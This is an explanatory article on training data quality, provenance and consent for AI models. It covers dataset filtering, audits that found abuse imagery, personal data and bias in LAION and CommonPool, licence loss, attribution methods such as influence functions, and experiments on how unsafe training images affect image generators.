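# Training data quality, provenance and consent, and how they shape AI behaviour

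## What do quality, provenance and consent mean for training data?

Training data are the examples from which developers build an AI model. Language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn from text such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Image generators learn from pictures with captions. Older prediction systems, such as those that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, learn from tables of records about people. Most of this material was created for other purposes, and often nobody asked the people who wrote it, drew it or appeared in it whether a company could use it to build a model.

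Training examples matter because a model contains few hand-written rules. It consists of numbers called parameters (billions of them, in a large language model), and training adjusts them until the model's output resembles the examples. Arguments about training data therefore often concern quality (whether the data are any good), provenance (where they came from) and consent (whether the people concerned agreed).

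### How developers build a model

Most companies say little about their training data, so the clearest accounts come from groups that publish everything, such as the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every stage of training its family of language models.

The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols, and text in languages other than English. This cut the collection by 84.6 percent, to 38.7 billion documents. Two thirds of those were exact copies of other documents, and removing these and near-copies left 9.7 billion. The team then used a small classifier to score each document for quality. In the example they plot, they drop the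 lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages and repeat the top 5 percent seven times.

About 3.15 billion web documents, one in eighty of the initial collection, remained for training. Academic PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia brought the full dataset to 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 76 percent of them from web pages.

The recipe has changed little since, though teams use different parts of it. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which concerns models small enough to run on a phone, filters for duplicates, language and length but trains no quality classifier of its own. It also deletes any document that shares a run of thirteen tokens with a test question, 2.3 million documents in all, to keep the model from scoring well just because it has already seen the questions.

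The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and two shorter stages on selected material took about 47 of the project's 56 days, on as many as 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may well follow a question with more questions.

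Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues first train it on prompts with worked replies, then on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if, say, its code passes the tests. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes another open model, reports using 871,000 examples for the worked-reply step, or 7.23 billion tokens, about one eight-hundredth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

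When people then use the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, and the model continues the text they enter. But developers can also collect users' conversations as training data. The Olmo 3 quality classifier, for example, was trained on examples of good text that came partly from WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots.

### Three properties that come apart

Data quality is how fit data are for a purpose. It includes accuracy, coverage, correct labels and the absence of harmful content. The Olmo 3 classifier, for example, learned to rate text highly if it resembles chatbot conversations, answers to instructions, or posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. Its examples of poor text came from a sample of ordinary web pages. Here, a "high-quality" page is one that looks like a helpful explanation, which is a reasonable standard for building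 an assistant but a strange one for studying dialect. No single blend of topics suited every task either. When the team gave more weight to pages on science and software, small trial models improved on average but got worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

Provenance is the record of who made the data, how and under what terms it was collected, and how it has been changed since. This record is often missing. One reason, according to Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, is that hundreds of datasets are often bundled into new ones with no standard place for the original documentation. They also note that companies have an incentive not to disclose their sources, because disclosure makes them easier to sue.

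*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of building a Tamil language model, contains a small example of the problem. The page for a Tamil version of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers from Stanford, lists a licence that permits commercial use. But the Stanford original has a non-commercial licence, and its creators ask that people use models trained on it only for research, so a developer who read only the Tamil page would misunderstand the terms.

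Consent is permission to train on data, given by the people who made the data or who appear in them. It differs from a copyright licence, because a photographer can license a portrait without asking the sitter. It also differs from public availability, as the Olmo 3 team's privacy filter shows. To decide which PDFs with personal details to drop, the team asked whether a document of that type was meant for the public. The filter keeps a conference paper that names its author's employer but drops a bank statement. It removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs that had reached that stage. This seems a sensible privacy rule, but it doesn't establish whether a researcher who published a paper for readers would agree to its use in training.

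A dataset can do well on some of these properties and badly on others. A pirate library may hold well-written novels and catalogue them carefully, but the novelists gave no permission. Public property records may be accurate and come straight from the registry, while the homeowners have no idea that anyone collected them for training. Volunteers may sign consent forms and pose for well-documented photographs, but if an annotator enters the wrong age for half of them, the data are unsuitable for teaching a system to estimate age. And if somebody loses the file that lists who donated a set of good texts, nobody can prove that the donors consented, even though they did.

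Some developers therefore run separate checks. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes those used for Apertus, a family of language models from Swiss public institutions. A new source of text must be publicly available and pass a review of its licence and provenance. It must also improve the scores of a small model that the team trains for 40,000 steps on ordinary web text and for 10,000 more on a mix containing 30 percent of the new text. The team also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may not fetch. If a site opts out this year, the team also removes its pages from earlier crawls.

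As the lost donor list illustrates, checking consent requires provenance, and this is the one real dependence among the three properties. Some image datasets keep only the address of a hosting service, so Xu and colleagues cannot tell which website showed the picture or whether its owner objected, and they record that opt-out filtering is unavailable. Even where page addresses survive, the result depends heavily on how one treats domains with no recorded preference. For MINT-1T, a large collection of images and text, removing the domains on the team's exclusion list discards about 2 percent of the data, while keeping only the images from domains that appear in a database of robots.txt files would discard about 96 percent.

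Many developers never face that choice because they download datasets that others compiled. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the team behind a model for European languages did no crawling and relies on the compilers to have checked for objections. Developers can also ask for permission directly when there is someone to ask. The developers in *Agaram 2.5B* wrote to two companies whose terms cover training on the output of their text-recognition systems, but neither had granted permission as of 26 October 2026.

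### "Garbage in, garbage out"

The saying "garbage in, garbage out" is older than machine learning, and the idea is older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines in the nineteenth century, recalled in his 1864 memoirs that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures. He wrote that he could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas" behind such a question, but he offered a partial answer. His Analytical Engine could be built so that if someone stopped it after the operator had entered a problem and turned its wheels to false digits, the next calculation would still be correct. This would protect the calculation from interference but would not correct a problem that had been entered wrongly, and Babbage himself thought the feature useless.

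The phrase came with the electronic computers of the 1950s. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reprints the earliest known printed use, from the *Hammond Times* of Indiana on 10 November 1957. William D. Mellin, an Army computer specialist, explains there that a sloppily programmed problem gives an incorrect answer because the machine "can't think for itself". Shapiro (2006), in *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found another use, by an unnamed consultant in the winter 1959 issue of *Business Quarterly*.

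By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying "garbage in, garbage out" in its modern sense, to the information that a naval supply centre fed into its computer. Within two months W. E. Patton, a reader of the *Los Angeles Times*, complained that data-processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend themselves, when a proper system ought to include controls on its input. He had a point, because the saying puts the fault in the data and leaves out the people who chose it.

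Nobody knows who coined "garbage in, garbage out". Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* traces the most popular claim, which credits George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor who remembered inventing the phrase for a course in 1958 or 1959. In a 2004 blog comment, though, Fuechsel asked whether he really had. An anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia in 2007, and another editor soon marked it as unsourced. A book then repeated it, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as its source. At least five books now tell the story, even though the Indiana article predates the course, so anyone who judged the claim by the number of copies would mistake repetition for confirmation.

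*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019), a law review article on crime prediction, adapts the older saying to systems that estimate a defendant's risk. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the past data, a system that predicts arrest will predict it more often for Black people in future. Mayson's argument rests on the choice of what to predict, so it holds even when the files report every arrest correctly, although the slogan makes the problem sound like one of faulty records.

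### What training minimises

For language models the saying has a mathematical core. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make a quantity called cross-entropy as small as possible. Take one context, such as the opening of a sentence. Let $p(x)$ be the share of cases in the data in which token $x$ comes next, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives to $x$. The cross-entropy is the average penalty

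$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, one with probability 1/8 costs three, and one of which the model was certain costs nothing. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ splits the penalty in two:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

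The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the data are, and no change to the model affects it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode samples from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. It is never negative, because $\ln t \le t-1$ implies that $\sum p\ln(q/p) \le \sum q - \sum p \le 0$ over the tokens that occur in the data, with equality only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every token. The penalty is therefore smallest when the model's distribution equals the data's. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes, the model's probabilities consequently come to reflect the frequencies in its training data.

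Suppose eight sentences in a training set begin "The capital of Australia is". Six continue with "Canberra" and two, wrongly, with "Sydney". Here is how three possible models would score.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Cross-entropy (bits) | Excess over the minimum, KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.811 | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.672 | 0.861 |

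The last model is the most accurate about Australia but scores worst. Training would move its probability for "Canberra" back towards 75 percent, because a quarter of the sentences are wrong and the formula gives the best score to a model that matches that error rate. Cleaning the data works by changing $p$. If the two "Sydney" sentences are copies of one page, deduplication leaves six "Canberra" sentences against one, and the best probability for "Canberra" rises to 6/7, or about 86 percent, with the same training method.

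So far this is "garbage in, garbage out" with the proportions filled in. The formula leaves a good deal unsettled:

- What do the data measure? Here $p$ counts sentences on web pages, and in a court's risk score the data may count arrests. Whether sentences track the truth, or arrests track crime, appears nowhere in the equation.
- How does the model extend to new cases? Most long passages occur only once, so there are no useful counts to match, and a small difference in cross-entropy can hide a large one in behaviour. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an extreme case: take a model that invents facts and mix it with one that recites training text 99 percent of the time. The mixture invents facts in fewer than 1 percent of its outputs, yet its penalty rises by at most $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits for a whole text.
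- What does later training do? Training on worked replies uses the same objective as pretraining, but reinforcement learning pursues a reward instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before and after that stage; the pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often it was right, and post-trained models may depart from this.
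- What do people do with the output? Software that always picks the likeliest word would print "Canberra" every time from the 75 percent model, while software that samples would print "Sydney" in one answer out of four. A court can meet a high risk score with detention or, as Mayson proposes, with support.

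## What is in the large datasets, and how can a model's output be traced to them?

The Canberra example depends on someone knowing that the training data contained eight sentences, two of them wrong. Nobody knows a large dataset that well. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION compiled for training image models, has about 5.85 billion entries. Looking at each for one second, without a break, would take a person 185 years. Auditors instead take samples, search for particular words, or compare files with lists of known material, and each method misses things that another would catch.

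### What auditors found

C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a text dataset that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot to train the language model T5. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted where its 156 billion tokens came from. The largest source was Google's patent site, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, though applicants can sometimes supply their own English version. Some of the older patents had been scanned from paper and converted to text by software, which often introduces spelling errors and drops words. C4 therefore contained a fair amount of machine-written text years before ChatGPT.

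The team also looked up where 175,000 randomly chosen pages were hosted. Just over half were in the United States. For every hundred pages hosted there, 3.4 were hosted in India and 0.03 in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough measure of where a page comes from, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent an American server, but the gap is very large. C4 also contained answers to some of the tests researchers use to grade models. For one summarisation test, 15.5 percent of the reference summaries appeared in it word for word.

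Dodge and colleagues also tried to connect the text with a model's behaviour. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on T5. Each question forced a choice between two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera. This is suggestive, but the team acknowledge that it is a correlation. Showing a cause would require changing the text and training the model again.

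Image datasets raise worse problems. LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, holds 413.9 million links to web images with their captions. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed ordinary words into its public search page and got pornography for "Latina", "aunty" and "big", including scenes of rape and doctored pictures of female celebrities. Search results depend on the search software as well as the data, so the team also checked the dataset's text directly. Of 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 11,782 (34 percent) also had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. LAION's own classifier had labelled only 164 of those 11,782 entries as unsafe. The share of entries with a sexual term was 28 percent for "Latina" and 16 percent for "nun".

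I wouldn't lean on those percentages.

The list of sexual words includes "hot", which also occurs inside "photo" and "hotel", so a simple string search would flag many harmless entries. The pictures themselves are stronger evidence, because a miscount can't account for them. Google trained its image generator, Imagen, partly on LAION-400M and then decided not to release it. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), one of Google's concerns was whether the LAION data had made the model biased.

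Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without opening any images, because researchers may not lawfully seek out such material. He began with entries that LAION's classifier had scored as probably unsafe and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, checked the matches. He then used the confirmed cases to find similar entries, scanned those too, and ran a classifier meant to detect uncatalogued abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that he found 3,226 suspected images from more than 32 million entries, and that outside checkers confirmed 1,008 of them.

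About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and he told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the dataset's entries with 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, and with Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links. LAION (2024) calls this an upper bound that refutes the larger estimates, but it covers only material that those organisations had catalogued by July 2024. The fingerprints also stop matching if anyone crops or resaves the file. Thiel's guess included images that nobody had catalogued, so the cleaned release doesn't settle how many there were.

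Publishing a corrected dataset risked exposing the links to abuse images, because anyone could find the deleted links by comparing it with the original. LAION therefore removed about 65 million other entries at the same time, chosen by their unsafe scores and by keywords, so that a comparison wouldn't show which links were illegal.

The most thorough search for personal information is *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which examined DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 set of 12.8 billion image links and captions. The researchers downloaded a random thousandth of the set, used software to flag possible personal documents, and checked those by eye. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

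Their count of résumés is an example of such an estimate. The team searched by keyword and found 3,634 images that they could still download. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake, and for 168 the team found a real person online who matched on at least three details, such as job title and university. Multiplying by a thousand and allowing for sampling error gives 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of identifiable people in the whole collection. This is a lower bound because many people have no public profile to match.

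CommonPool's compilers tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces where the first detector had found none. That implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full set. Most of those faces are tiny and hard to recognise, though some are sharp.

### Harm without any output

People can suffer from having their pictures in a dataset even if a model never reproduces them. LAION-5B and CommonPool contain links to images, so each laboratory that wants the images must download its own copies. For a victim of child abuse, this means strangers keep making new copies of images of the crime. Some victims appear repeatedly, which the Stanford report describes as a harm in itself.

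The danger with identity documents is fraud. Anyone who finds a card number can use it, and people had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times by the time of the audit. The collection also makes people easier to find. A name on one website, a face on another and a location hidden in a photograph's file data are hard to connect, a protection that legal scholars call practical obscurity. CommonPool puts this kind of information in one searchable table. The software uses coordinates to blur faces, and anyone who turns the blurring off can use the same coordinates to locate the faces exactly.

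People also lose the ability to withdraw their information. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the website had refused permission, but the captions remain in the table. If a parent deletes a photograph of a child in hospital, a caption giving the child's name and illness stays in the dataset. When someone complained of finding their medical records through LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website was responsible because LAION hosted no images.

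Many of the people in CommonPool chose to publish something. One high-school student gave a newspaper a photograph from a queer event for an interview, and job-seekers posted résumés to get hired. But the résumés also list the phone numbers of referees, who may not have agreed to publish anything.

### How licences and origins get lost

Suppose a university compiles questions from a forum whose terms forbid commercial use. A student translates them and uploads the result to a hosting site, leaving the licence field blank. Somebody else merges this with forty other datasets and puts a permissive software licence on the bundle. A company downloads the bundle, reads that licence and uses the data commercially, because the forum's restriction was lost along the way even though nobody lied.

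Datasets are often shared with missing or incorrect licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traces the history of 1,858 datasets, in 44 popular collections, that developers use for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70 percent of them, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. In a recent case, the Tamil version of Alpaca had a commercial licence although the original's licence was non-commercial. The same group's follow-up, presented in 2025, covered almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80 percent of the material in the widely used ones came from sources that restrict commercial use.

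A correct licence may not help much either. CommonPool's licence permits commercial use, even though its creators say the data are for academic research. The licence also covers only the table of links and captions, so it gives no rights to the images. Many dataset makers borrow licences written for software, which contain little about training.

Images lose their origins in a similar way. According to Knowing Machines, about one in forty pairs in LAION-5B comes from Pinterest, where people collect pictures they found elsewhere. The address in the dataset leads to Pinterest's copy and does not identify the photographer. Of the 168 résumés Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 107 were hosted on Bing or Pinterest image servers. The résumés' owners may never have visited either site.

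### Datasheets and context

One remedy is better documentation. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would answer standard questions about why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and which uses to avoid.

This works well for a few thousand photographs of volunteers. But Dodge and colleagues point out that nobody can answer many of the questions for web text, because the pages don't record who wrote them. They suggest describing which websites the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed, all of which can be measured. A datasheet also can't stop anyone from using the data. Developers downloaded CommonPool even though its datasheet warned, correctly, that it very probably included sensitive data,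 and the warning didn't help people who didn't know they were in the collection.

Archivists have a deeper objection, that a list of sources isn't provenance at all. Since the nineteenth century they have kept the records of one person or office together, in their original order, because a letter means less when separated from the letter it answers. Many now also count the wider circumstances of a record as part of its provenance. The archivist Tom Nesmith gives the example of a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept in 1802 and 1803. A conventional description would name Steinbruck and his employer, but other people also shaped what a reader now sees. Steinbruck wrote on birchbark, as local Aboriginal people did, and he had married an Aboriginal woman. His family later kept the journal, and editors and translators turned it into a book.

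By that standard, the web address of the student's photograph is a poor record because it omits the interview that explains why the picture was public. The archivists seem right that this kind of context is lost, but their methods would be hard to apply to 12.8 billion items. A developer who took those methods seriously would probably have to collect far less.

### Tracing an output by exact matching

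Audits describe a dataset as a whole, but people often want to know why a model wrote a particular sentence. If the training data are open, the simplest approach is to search them for the same words.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its Olmo models, takes a few seconds to search trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. Its index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so finding a phrase takes a few dozen comparisons. For each word in the answer, the program finds the longest stretch starting there that appears verbatim in the data. It keeps the stretches that are long and made of uncommon words, retrieves documents that contain them, and lists the documents most relevant to the conversation first.

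A match proves that the words were in the training data, and if the passage is long and distinctive, the model probably copied it. But a match doesn't prove that the model wrote the sentence because of that document. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a search of the training data might return pages that make this mistake, along with a quiz site that quotes the sentence to correct it. The absence of a match proves even less, since a model can learn a claim from one wording and repeat it in another, or in another language.

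### Influence functions

Researchers could test whether a document caused a model's answer by removing it from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether the answer changes. Doing this for billions of documents is impractical. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters, $N$ the number of training examples, and $L(z,\theta)$ the penalty on example $z$. Let $f(\theta)$ be whatever one wants to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer. Now give $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the average penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition shows that the parameters move by $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of weight, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalty. Removing $z$ corresponds to a weight of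 $-1/N$, so

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which $z$ had kept the parameters from moving. $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters, and $\nabla f$ converts their movement into a change in the answer.

The Canberra example is small enough to check the formula against retraining. The model has one parameter, the log-odds of "Canberra", and gives it a probability of 75 percent. For a "Sydney" sentence, the gradient of the penalty is 0.75, while $\nabla f$ and $H$ are both $0.75 \times 0.25$, so they cancel. The formula predicts that deleting one "Sydney" sentence raises the probability by $0.75/8$, to 84.4 percent. Retraining gives 6/7, or 85.7 percent. For deleting both, the formula predicts 93.8 percent, but the true value is 100 percent. The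 error is larger because the formula is a straight-line estimate, which gets less accurate as the change grows.

The method is even harder to apply to large models. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, which it rarely does. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers use an approximation, the best known being EK-FAC. The result is closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model than to the effect of retraining it from scratch. Also, if 500 pages contain the same false claim, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though together they produced the answer.

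Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested how well such methods work in practice. In one task, the methods had to find the training texts behind a fact that the model had learned. The team swapped names in those texts (Google for Microsoft, say) so that a search for shared words wouldn't give the answer away. In another, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then made this harder by adding safe replies, such as refusals, to similar unsafe requests. These are the results for Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters:

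| Method | Relevant texts found in top 50 | Unsafe examples (1 = perfect ranking) | Same, with safe replies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 30.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 37.6% | 0.672 | 0.498 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 46.5% | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of gradients (LESS) | 50.0% | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text | not tested | 0.827 | 0.817 |

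The influence function beat keyword search at finding facts but missed more than half of the relevant texts. It did worse than simply comparing representations on unsafe examples, and it often misidentified refusals as the harmful replies they resembled. The ranking of methods also changed from task to task. On a Llama model of similar size, comparing representations found more of the relevant texts than EK-FAC did.

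The scores carry some causal information. When Jiao and colleagues deleted the examples that attribution methods ranked highest and retrained, the model's factual answers changed the most. An influence score is therefore a reasonable guide to which documents to test. It is weak proof that a particular novelist's book caused a particular sentence, so a court would do well to ask for retraining without the book. That takes a lot of compute even for small models, because the less demanding versions of the removal test still need hundreds of training runs.

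### What outsiders can't check

Exact matching requires the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. Most commercial developers publish neither, so outsiders can't tell whether a closed model was trained on their medical photographs, whether its developer respected a licence, or whether it scored well on a test because the answers were in its training data. They can try to get the model to reproduce a passage, which would show that the passage was in the data, but a failed attempt wouldn't rule it out. Some disclosure laws now require summaries of training data, but these aren't detailed enough to answer such questions.

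Thiel told Hendrix that he could examine LAION-5B only because its makers had been open about it, and that he expected other generators to have the same problem to varying degrees. A later case supports this. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that during 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse items in data it had gathered for its models. The company removed them before training. According to NewsX, Amazon told reporters that it tends to over-report, so the total probably includes many false alarms. Nearly all of the suspected material came from outside sources such as the public web.

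Amazon said it couldn't provide details of where the child sexual abuse material in its AI training data came from. The American centre that collects such reports passes them on so that police can find the children and the abusers, which requires knowing where an image came from. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the centre called Amazon's reports "inactionable".

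## How much bad data does it take to change what a model does?

To find out how much the pornography and racist captions in a dataset affect a model, researchers have to compare models trained on different amounts of bad data, preferably with everything else the same.

### Do bigger datasets contain more hate?

An early comparison used existing datasets and models. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier flagged 0.298 percent of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent from the larger one. The team reports a rise of about 12 percent, a cautious figure because it compares the low end of the larger dataset's estimate with the high end of the smaller one's. In absolute terms, the larger dataset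 had about one more flagged caption per 2,200.

But the larger dataset was also filtered less strictly. LAION keeps a picture only if a model called CLIP scores the caption as a good enough match, and it lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the extra hate, and also suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. In either case, the compilers' choices would have brought in the extra hate, and a more careful team might have built an equally large dataset without it. A later version of the audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), adds that filtering by LAION's unsafe scores can't remove all the hateful captions, because the scores rate only the images.

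The team also tested two models that match pictures with captions. Both had the same design, but each was trained on a different one of the two datasets. For each of 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects gave consent and were paid, the models chose from eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The model trained on the smaller dataset labelled 14.0 percent of the Black men and 21.2 percent of the Black women "criminal". The model trained on the larger dataset gave that label to 77.4 percent of the Black men and 41.3 percent of the Black women.

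This result is weak evidence about hateful captions, though it is alarming for anyone who might use such a model to sort photographs of people. Seven of the eight labels are offensive, and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so a small shift in the scores could change which label scores highest. The comparison also uses only one model per dataset, and a second training run might have given different numbers.

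### Changing only the share of unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by training the models themselves. They started with 7.94 million pictures made by other image generators. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2 percent) as unsafe, in categories such as nudity, violence and weapons. The team then built seven versions of the dataset and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on each, with identical settings. Each trained model produced 10,000 pictures, which LlavaGuard also classified.

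| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but with diminishing effect. The first 1.2 percent added about four points, while going from 5 to 9.6 percent added less than one.

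The last three rows separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number. Two of the datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 7.94 million images and the other among a million. The model trained on the smaller dataset produced unsafe images 26.2 percent of the time, against 20.6 percent for the other. Cutting the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100 while keeping their share at 1.2 percent barely changed the rate. So the share seems to matter more than the number. The model trained on only 100,000 images is an exception, perhaps because its training data had too little variety for it to learn properly.

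Repetition could also explain the difference. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, or 25.6 million viewings in all, so each of the 96,000 unsafe images came up about three times in the larger dataset and about 26 times in the smaller one. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6 percent unsafe images, which doubled the number of viewings. The unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, whereas doubling the share of unsafe images added 1.6 points. This check used a single training run, but it supports the team's conclusion.

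### What "17-fold amplification" means

Friedrich and colleagues report that a model trained on data that was 1.2 percent unsafe produced unsafe outputs 20.6 percent of the time, which they call "a 17-fold amplification". This figure is misleading because 9,000 of the 10,000 test prompts were designed to elicit unsafe pictures. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe pictures about 1 percent of the time, regardless of how many unsafe pictures it had trained on.

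Let $a$ be the share of adversarial prompts. For the model trained on the original data, the rates were 22.8 percent on adversarial prompts and 0.9 percent on ordinary ones, so

$$\text{overall unsafe rate} = 22.8\,a + 0.9\,(1-a)\ \text{percent}.$$

With $a = 0.9$ this gives the reported 20.6 percent. If one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, it would give 1.1 percent, and there would be no amplification. The ratio is also undefined for the model trained without flagged images, because 16.6 percent of its outputs were flagged but 0 percent of its training images were.

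The better measure is the difference between the two models, about four points. That is still a worthwhile gain. By removing 96,000 images out of nearly eight million, the team cut unsafe outputs by a fifth, with no measurable loss of image quality. (Filtering language models is less straightforward, since some toxic text can make later correction easier.)

The result on ordinary prompts also needs some care, because each figure rests on between 5 and 15 unsafe pictures and an effect of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as civitai.com, where ordinary users share what they generate, so they weren't all written by safety researchers.

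### Why unsafe pictures remain

A model trained without any flagged images still made unsafe ones, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some in the training data. The team therefore built a stricter dataset, keeping only images that four classifiers all labelled safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the images but lowered the unsafe rate only to 13.6 percent. Training instead on 1.5 million filtered real images from the web raised it to 23.1 percent.

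Friedrich and colleagues think the model combines harmless things into harmful scenes. A model that can draw a person, a knife and a red liquid has most of what it needs to draw a stabbing. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, also contributes. When the team swapped in an encoder that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe concepts, the rate fell to 9.6 percent. The "0 percent" figure describes only the pictures in the final dataset. The standard encoder had already learned from other text, and the generators that made the pictures had learned from data the team had not filtered.

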